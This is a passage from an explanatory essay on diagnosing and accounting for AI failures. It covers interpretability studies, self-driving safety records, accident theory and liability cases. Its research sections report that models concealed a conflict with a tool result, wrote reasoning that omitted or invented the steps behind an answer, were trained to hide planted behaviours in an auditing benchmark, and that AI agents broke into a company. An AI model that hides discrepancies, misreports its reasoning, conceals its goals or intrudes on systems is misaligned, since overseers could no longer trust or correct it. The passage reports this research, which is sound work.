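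Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models, as reported in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. By strengthening single features, they got misaligned answers from aligned models up to 62% of the time. They could also return misaligned models almost to normal. These interventions are good evidence about the internal cause. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the features' origin and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is weaker evidence, because a feature that responds to villains may have formed from other text. Training a model without such stories would be a better but expensive test.

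*Concept Influence* connects features with training data using less computation. It ranks training examples by their effect on an internal concept instead of on a single output. Its approximations ran more than 20 times faster than methods that calculate gradients, and their results were competitive when the training and test material were closely alike.

### A fault in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's researchers used a newer tool to diagnose a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the investigation, which used two modified copies of the model. One turns the numbers at a given point inside Claude into a short text, and the other tries to recover the numbers from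 that text alone. Training rewards both for accurate recovery, so the text should hold much of the information in the numbers.

The texts suggested that Claude was treating the user as a non-native speaker of English. In one case, Claude replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The texts referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In five such cases, the texts mentioned the language of the reply well before Claude used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

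The researchers suspected that somebody had translated foreign-language prompts into English for the training data but left the replies in the original language. They later found training examples that matched this description. This is a rare published case in which looking inside a large commercial model led to a likely cause. The evidence would be stronger if retraining without those examples fixed the problem. An engineer might have reached the same theory without the tool, by searching the training data for English prompts with Russian replies.

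The researchers also studied why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. They gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and circuit tracing supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

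But the texts often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring words. They could check this only for claims about the input, because nobody knows the right answers for claims about what the model was "thinking". The texts' fluency is not evidence of accuracy, since the researchers started the training with summaries written by another Claude model.

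### The model's own account

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. An investigator can read this text without special tools, but it may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers measure such omissions with a test described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint that a Stanford professor favours an option the model didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

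*Lie to Me* (2026) ran tests of this kind on reasoning models from several developers, and its results depended heavily on how it judged the reasoning. It found that 69.7% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint when a Claude model was the judge, and 82.6% when the judge was a combination of keyword rules and another model. The two judges differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that invite the model to agree with the user. A single percentage for how "faithful" a model's reasoning is therefore means little unless the researchers explain how they judged it.

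The written reasoning was still more informative than the final answers, which often left out hints acknowledged in the reasoning. A company that keeps only the answers therefore loses useful evidence.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the way researchers score these tests. Reasoning that leaves out the hint may still describe other steps accurately. A model may also mention the hint only when it checks its answer at the end, even though the hint had no effect. Both objections are fair, but an accurate account of the other steps is little help to an investigator if the missing step caused the failure.

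A model sometimes invents the steps it says it followed. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a hard math problem and a wrong hint. Claude produced a convincing step-by-step solution that agreed with the hint, but circuit tracing found no sign that it had done the calculation. Anyone looking for the mistake in the written solution would have been checking steps that Claude apparently never carried out.

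In August 2026, investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used records of OpenAI agents' reasoning to infer why the agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

Asking a model afterwards why it did something is riskier still, because the reply is newly generated text that may not draw on the calculations behind the original answer. Training may improve such replies. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at it, even on hint tests that their training had not included. Training models to explain their behaviour in free text produced weaker, mixed results.

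### Routine diagnosis or plausible stories?

Some researchers expect tools like these to make diagnosis routine. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that interpretability can identify why models fail and could link a developer's choices of data and training to their effects. This would be valuable because retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new faults. The language fault in Opus 4.6 is a good example of what these researchers have in mind. Developers can also build some models to be easier to inspect. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes models that must base their output on concepts chosen by experts. In one case, doctors' corrections significantly improved a model that assesses arthritis in knee X-rays. However, experts have to supply the concepts, which often don't transfer to other tasks.

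Sceptics reply that the tools produce plausible explanations that are hard to verify. The bird outlines from scrambled networks and the invented mathematics support this view. OpenAI also traced the goblins to a reward signal by comparing outputs and scores, without any published use of these tools. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* itself notes that the most powerful models are often proprietary, so outsiders can't apply the methods to them.

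To investigate this dispute, Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected behaviours from language models and had an AI agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each, changing the prompt and generating new responses. In one example, the agent attributed a model's coding error to misleading names in the code. If that explanation was right, changing the names would remove the error. The researchers then asked other agents to predict whether particular changes would alter the behaviour. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including the one that had helped with Opus 4.6.

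None of the tools improved the predictions. Their outputs usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. The outputs almost never described one as causing the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, so the tools might do better on complicated ones such as deception. Still, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence". Most of these researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the company uses such tools to assess its own models, so they had little reason to exaggerate the tools' failure.

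The best way to settle the dispute is to plant known faults in models and count how often investigators find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 versions of a language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and the researchers had trained it not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

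| What the agent could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper that starts the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper that makes the model continue ordinary text | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools did not look inside the model. How well the tools that did worked depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by about four points on the models trained most strongly against confessing. Some agents wasted time on false leads, and others didn't use the good evidence they received. For example, one tool found features related to programming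 competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents and found that those with the new text-producing tool identified the root cause more often than the others. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at only 12 to 15%, though that is four to five times the rate of the alternatives.

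These trials only partly resemble an accident investigation. In AuditBench the agent must find an unknown behaviour, whereas an accident investigator usually knows what went wrong and is looking for the cause. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often an agent would report a problem in a sound model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

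In a closer test of diagnosis, researchers would give investigators a symptom and ask for its cause. They could produce the same symptom in several models by different means, such as bad training examples in one, a faulty reward in another and a line in the system prompt in a third. They would count wrong answers as well as right ones. Sindlinger and colleagues come close to this for training data, and Karvonen and colleagues for prompts. Even a tool that was right only 15% of the time could be useful if investigators could easily check its suggestions with counterfactual tests. If they had to accept its suggestions unchecked, they would usually blame the wrong cause.

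## Can a system be trusted on its record if its errors cannot be explained?

Engineers can often trace a failure to a wrong setting or a faulty rule, but the tools for looking inside a model rarely give them a verified cause. Hospitals and regulators therefore have to decide whether to allow a system that performs well on average but makes errors nobody can explain.

### The case for judging by results

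Doctors have long had to decide whether to prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons. In *Intellectual Debt*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain quotes the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, which states that the drug's mechanism is unknown. A version of the essay that The Living Library reposted adds that chemists discovered aspirin in 1897 but nobody convincingly explained how it worked until 1995.

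The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine, checking that a method works can matter more than explaining how. He writes that the most powerful learning techniques are often more accurate but make it harder for us to see what the model has learned. Suppose an opaque program misses 4 cancers in every 100 and a program that doctors can follow misses 7. A hospital that sees 1,000 cancer patients would miss 30 more cancers if it used the second program.

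This argument's standard is higher than it may seem. Watson for Oncology would not have met it, because most hospitals compared its advice with their doctors' choices rather than with patients' outcomes.

### Readable models and intellectual debt

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models people can understand instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. The saliency maps that stayed the same after researchers scrambled the network support her distrust of added explanations.

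Her proposal would lead to more errors if readable models were always less accurate, but *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether any high-stakes decision needs an opaque model and says that most developers never try to build a readable one. The hospital could find out for its own case by having both kinds built and testing them on the same patients. If the readable program also missed only 4 cancers in 100, London's argument would give no reason to prefer the opaque one. If it missed 7, the hospital would know that choosing it meant missing 3 more cancers in every 100.

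Readable models suit decisions based on a few facts, such as age and blood pressure, because a doctor can add up the score herself. They are much harder to build for camera images, where a single pixel means nothing on its own. Nobody has shown that a model a person can follow could drive a taxi through a city.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* also counts proprietary models as black boxes. This kind of opacity has a simpler remedy. The paper mentions that during the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the government's air quality index with an outside company's secret model. The company could have let others check that model by publishing it.

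Zittrain (2019) accepts that unexplained answers can be consistently right, but he argues that people build up "intellectual debt" when they use such answers without finding out why they work. He worries most about systems that use one another's output, because these systems can interact the way drugs do.

Suppose a hospital buys two programs with excellent records, one to predict which patients will get worse and the other to send nurses to them. The nurses prevent many of the emergencies. When the developer retrains the first program on the new records, it rates these patients as low-risk, so the second program stops sending nurses. An engineer could find this fault, but only if she thought to study the two programs together, and a hospital with ten programs has 45 pairs to study.

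### How many miles are enough?

Driving is a good test of London's argument because companies can count both crashes and miles. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over roughly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer whose cars have driven n miles without a death can be 95% confident that their true rate is below 3/n. To show that they at least match human drivers, it needs

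n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe before release by test-driving alone. They would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, or even hundreds of billions, depending on the safety claim they wanted to prove.

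Testing for more common events takes far fewer miles. Human drivers in the cities where the driverless-taxi company Waymo operates have about 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles, so a developer could show that its system matches that rate by driving less than 2 million miles without such a crash. Testers can also reject a poor system quickly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track in Michigan. The system showed only 6 of 14 driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

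### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has carried passengers without anyone in the driver's seat since 2020. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the newest independent comparison, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. It compares Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas and years.

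Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even trivial crashes of driverless cars, whereas people often don't report their own. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) therefore compares only crashes for which the researchers judged, from the companies' descriptions, that a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes across all companies met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

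Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance, so chance cannot explain the gap. The weak point is the researchers' judgement about which crashes were too minor to count. To erase the difference, they would have had to wrongly exclude about 136 of Waymo's driverless crashes, nearly a quarter of all those they set aside. About half of all human crashes go unreported, so the estimated human rate is probably too low, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

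The results vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that figure is based on few crashes. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

IIHS does not say whether its study was peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's researchers, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*.

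Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark. The company benefits from a favorable result, but it publishes the data and adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its taxis drive. It cannot adjust for the time of day, and it compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and sleepy ones. It also says its cars have not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

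Empty taxis make injury figures harder to compare, because nobody inside can be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about two fifths of the gap in severity. They have less effect on the number of crashes, and Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Waymo's rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag fired is 82% below the human rate.

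Waymo's cars have very probably crashed less often than the average driver would have on the same streets. The evidence for this is much better than Tesla's safety statistics, which do not compare like with like. Waymo's result doesn't extend to other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage.

### What an update does to a record

A modafinil tablet sold today contains the same molecule as the tablets in the original trials, whereas Waymo keeps changing its software. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, a single version would need more than two and a half years to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would have replaced it long before then.

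Waymo pools the miles of all its releases when it calculates crash rates, because dividing them by release would leave too few crashes to compare. It decides whether a new version is ready using tests and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. The pooled record shows that this process has worked well on average, but not that the latest version is as good as the earlier ones.

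### The school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop. In autumn 2025, several of Waymo's taxis stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while the arm was still out.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An older feature kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way, and moved off. Google's engineers had described this kind of entanglement ten years earlier.

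The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. In December the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

At two million miles a week, the fleet drove at least 14 million miles with this fault, but it did not appear in the crash record. As Streetsblog notes, the IIHS comparison includes only collisions. Even a fault that hurt people could go unnoticed in an average crash rate. If one had caused an injury crash every week, it would have added 0.5 crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.67. The total of 1.17 would still have been far below the human benchmark of 3.77.

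The violations continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 by late January 2026, some of them after the recall. Schools in Atlanta had counted nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta violations happened before the August release, that release cannot have caused them.

One later violation happened differently. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, a worker in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this. NTSB's preliminary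 account does not explain why the worker answered "No".

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the violations came after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. The cause of the first violations is fairly well established, if Waymo's filing is right, but the causes of the later ones are mostly unknown.

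*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it is safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, as five other vehicles passed the same bus as a Waymo vehicle on 12 January. But Waymo's recall filing refers to data on human drivers without giving any figures. A fault in Waymo's software is also present in every car that runs it, whereas a careless driver endangers only the children on her own route. However, one update can correct the whole fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers.

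### Are accidents inevitable in complex systems?

The remote assistant's part in the Austin case fits the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

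Perrow warned that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds parts that may interact. He also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems place contradictory demands on managers, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. He recommended abandoning a few technologies, including nuclear power.

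Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to refute him. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and leave little time to correct mistakes, yet they have very few serious accidents for the number of flights they handle. The researchers found that staff treated small errors as warnings, trained constantly and let the person with the most relevant knowledge decide, regardless of rank. Even a junior sailor could halt landings on a carrier if she saw something wrong.

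These studies show that good organisation can make dangerous work much safer, but they do not quite refute Perrow. The researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show how many others had worked the same way and failed. A clean record also proves little when accidents are very rare. By the rule of three, 40 years without a disaster is consistent with a true rate of one every 13 years.

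The political scientist Scott Sagan examined one such record in *The Limits of Safety*, his 1993 book on American nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarms. At an airfield in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signaled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

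Other researchers have applied both theories to AI. In 2018 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that AI systems are prone to the kind of accident Perrow described. In 2019 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that where errors could be catastrophic, the people and the AI must work together as a high-reliability organisation.

Perrow's theory fits some AI failures better than others. The compiler bug in Claude, which a workaround had hidden, was a complex interaction. But a chatbot that only answers questions is loosely coupled to the world. Users can ignore a bad answer, and OpenAI was able to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o within about a day. Coupling is tighter when software acts without waiting for approval, as Knight Capital's trading system did.

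A crash usually involves only a few vehicles, but all the cars in a self-driving taxi fleet share software and depend on the same surroundings. Lung and Carlson report that during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other traffic because the traffic lights were out. Thousands of human drivers would have made different mistakes at different times. We can therefore learn little from crash rates on ordinary days about failures that stop many cars at once.

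### Release, monitoring and withdrawal

Each position leads to different rules for using an unexplained system. Most of these writers did not set out a full policy, so the table is partly inference.

| Position | Release | Monitoring | Withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results are enough (London) | After tests show that it works | Keep measuring results | When an alternative does better |
| Readable models (Rudin) | Opaque models only if no readable one is as good | Check reasons as well as results | When the model's reasons prove wrong |
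| Intellectual debt (Zittrain) | After testing it with the systems it will affect | Record which systems use its output | Keep a way to work without it |
| Normal accidents (Perrow) | Not where an accident would be catastrophic | Expect it to miss some dangers | Allow time and room to stop a failure |
| High reliability (La Porte, Roberts) | Only in organisations fit to run it | Investigate near misses | Let front-line staff stop it |

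The sharpest disagreement is about whether to release such systems. London's argument supports releasing Waymo's taxis, since they have a good record and no readable model can replace them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* goes further, arguing that widespread use would make the cars safer because they would travel more miles and improve faster. Perrow's argument is weak against a single taxi but stronger against putting the same software in most of a country's cars, because one bad update could then cause thousands of crashes in a day.

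The two sides are closer on monitoring. Anyone who relies on results needs them for the current version, broken down by the situations that matter and including near misses, such as one with a school bus, even if nobody is hurt. Rudin and Zittrain would want this information too, but they would also want to know more.

All the positions also allow an operator to restrict a system before anyone can explain or repair it. Waymo did so twice in 2026, according to NHTSA recall notices. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on fast roads, it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it worked on a remedy. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones.

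Waymo was slower to accept such a limit for school buses. The Austin school district had asked it to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. In late January 2026 the district was still asking. Waymo would have lost a few hours of business on school days, but it could have applied the restriction without knowing why its cars were passing the buses.

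## Who is liable when nobody can show why the system failed?

An operator can restrict a faulty system before anyone has explained its errors, but a person the system has already hurt may need an explanation to get compensation. Someone who sues over an injury must usually prove that the defendant was careless or sold a defective product, and that this caused the harm. Most of the evidence is in the developer's logs, test results and training records. If the claimant can't get this evidence, or it doesn't reveal the cause, she may lose the case and bear the whole cost of the failure herself.

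### A gap in responsibility?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create a deeper problem than missing evidence, because it would be unjust to hold their makers or operators responsible for some of the machines' errors. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they control it and can predict roughly what it will do, but neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict all its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

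In practice, people usually find someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a common pattern in which a person who only partly controlled an automated system takes the blame for it, which protects the system and its maker. She named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator in Uber's car at Tempe fits the description fairly well. She deserves some of the blame, but Uber had weakened the safeguards around her.

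The main reply to Matthias is that people can be held responsible for deciding to deploy the system. A tiger's owner cannot predict whom it will bite, but she knows it is dangerous, and many legal systems hold her liable for injuries even if she was careful. Similarly, a company that releases a learned model knows that the model will make some errors, though nobody can predict which ones.

This reply justifies compensation better than it justifies blame. If a hospital sensibly chooses a program that misses fewer cancers than its doctors, it seems wrong to blame the hospital for a cancer the program misses, but somebody can still compensate the patient. The reply also leaves open whose decision counts, since the developer chose to sell the program and the hospital chose to use it.

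### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page saying they could not. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

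*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, does not explain why the chatbot made its mistake. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so it may have been following a badly written script rather than using a learned model.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

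Moffatt still had to show that the airline had been careless. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate or explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

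The decision shows that a claimant can win without anyone explaining the error, but it is a weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Rivers did not consider what precautions a careful airline would have taken. If Air Canada had proved that it tested the chatbot on thousands of questions and found almost no mistakes, he would have had to decide whether one wrong answer was enough to show carelessness.

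### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a dark two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was travelling at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

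The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists the facts both sides accepted. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither warned McGee about them nor braked. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, and the car did not indicate why. More than a minute earlier, the display had warned McGee that cruise control would not brake while he overrode it. The two sides disagreed about whether his foot on the accelerator had also disabled emergency braking. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the victims, conceded that he had never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated.

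The victims' case therefore relied more on Tesla's decisions than on what had happened inside the software. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla's systems recorded this behaviour, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

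Even with this evidence, causation was hard to prove. Mary Cummings, another expert for the victims, thought the changes in Tesla's 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have lost access to Autopilot that day. But she accepted that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot.

Tesla tried to show that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the crash. Its expert drove a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo at a target vehicle. Judge Beth Bloom excluded his daytime tests at 25 mph because they were too unlike the crash, but found his tests at night and at the right speed similar enough. Such tests can show whether a better design was available, even if they don't explain why Tesla's design failed.

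Judge Bloom dismissed two of the four claims before trial, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence law firm WSHB. One was that Tesla had misled the victims, to whom it owed no direct duty under Florida law. The other was that the car had a manufacturing defect. This usually means that one item departed from its design, which is hard to apply to software that is identical in every car. The jury could still consider whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that earlier cases had not involved a victim outside the Tesla.

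### The missing snapshot

After a crash, a Tesla normally packs its camera and sensor data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. The victims' lawyers began asking for this data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had never received the complete file.

In 2024 the lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a hacker known as greentheonly searched a copy of one computer's contents and within minutes found the data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

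The same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) records that the victims accused Tesla of hiding the data and asked for a judgment in their favour without a trial. Tesla said it had searched in good faith and made, at worst, a careless mistake. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to repay what the victims had spent recovering the data.

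A video made from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, the car was less than two seconds from the Tahoe. Braking hard, at 0.9 g, it would have needed about 143 feet to stop, which left 0.3 seconds to react. It might therefore have stopped in time, and could at least have hit the Tahoe much more slowly. An alarm at that moment would have come too late for most drivers. The victims' lawyers also claimed that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, almost four seconds away.

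Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video helped the company because it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. That is also plausible, since McGee had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed. The recovered data established much of what happened, but jurors still had to decide how to divide the blame.

### The verdict and the appeal

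In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had settled with the victims separately, responsible for the rest. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

The figure of 33% is the jurors' judgement of how much Tesla's choices mattered compared with McGee's. No experiment could have produced it, and another jury with the same evidence might have chosen 10% or 60%. Elish's idea helps explain why the verdict was unusual. Tesla argued that McGee was fully to blame, which had worked well for it in earlier cases, but this jury gave him most of the blame rather than all of it.

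Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In November 2026 it was still urging that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal since then.

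### Europe's answer to the problem of proof

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 law still covers older products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law.

Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, even if the customer only uses it over the internet. Matthias's argument has little force here, because lawmakers wrote in the preamble that a manufacturer whose product can develop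 unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees the documents. The judge can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. In some situations, the court must presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

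| Situation | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
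| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever the claimant cannot prove, or both |

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The European Union's lawmakers wrote the last one with systems like learned models in mind. They name machine learning as an example of complexity, and say that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

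### A missed bleed

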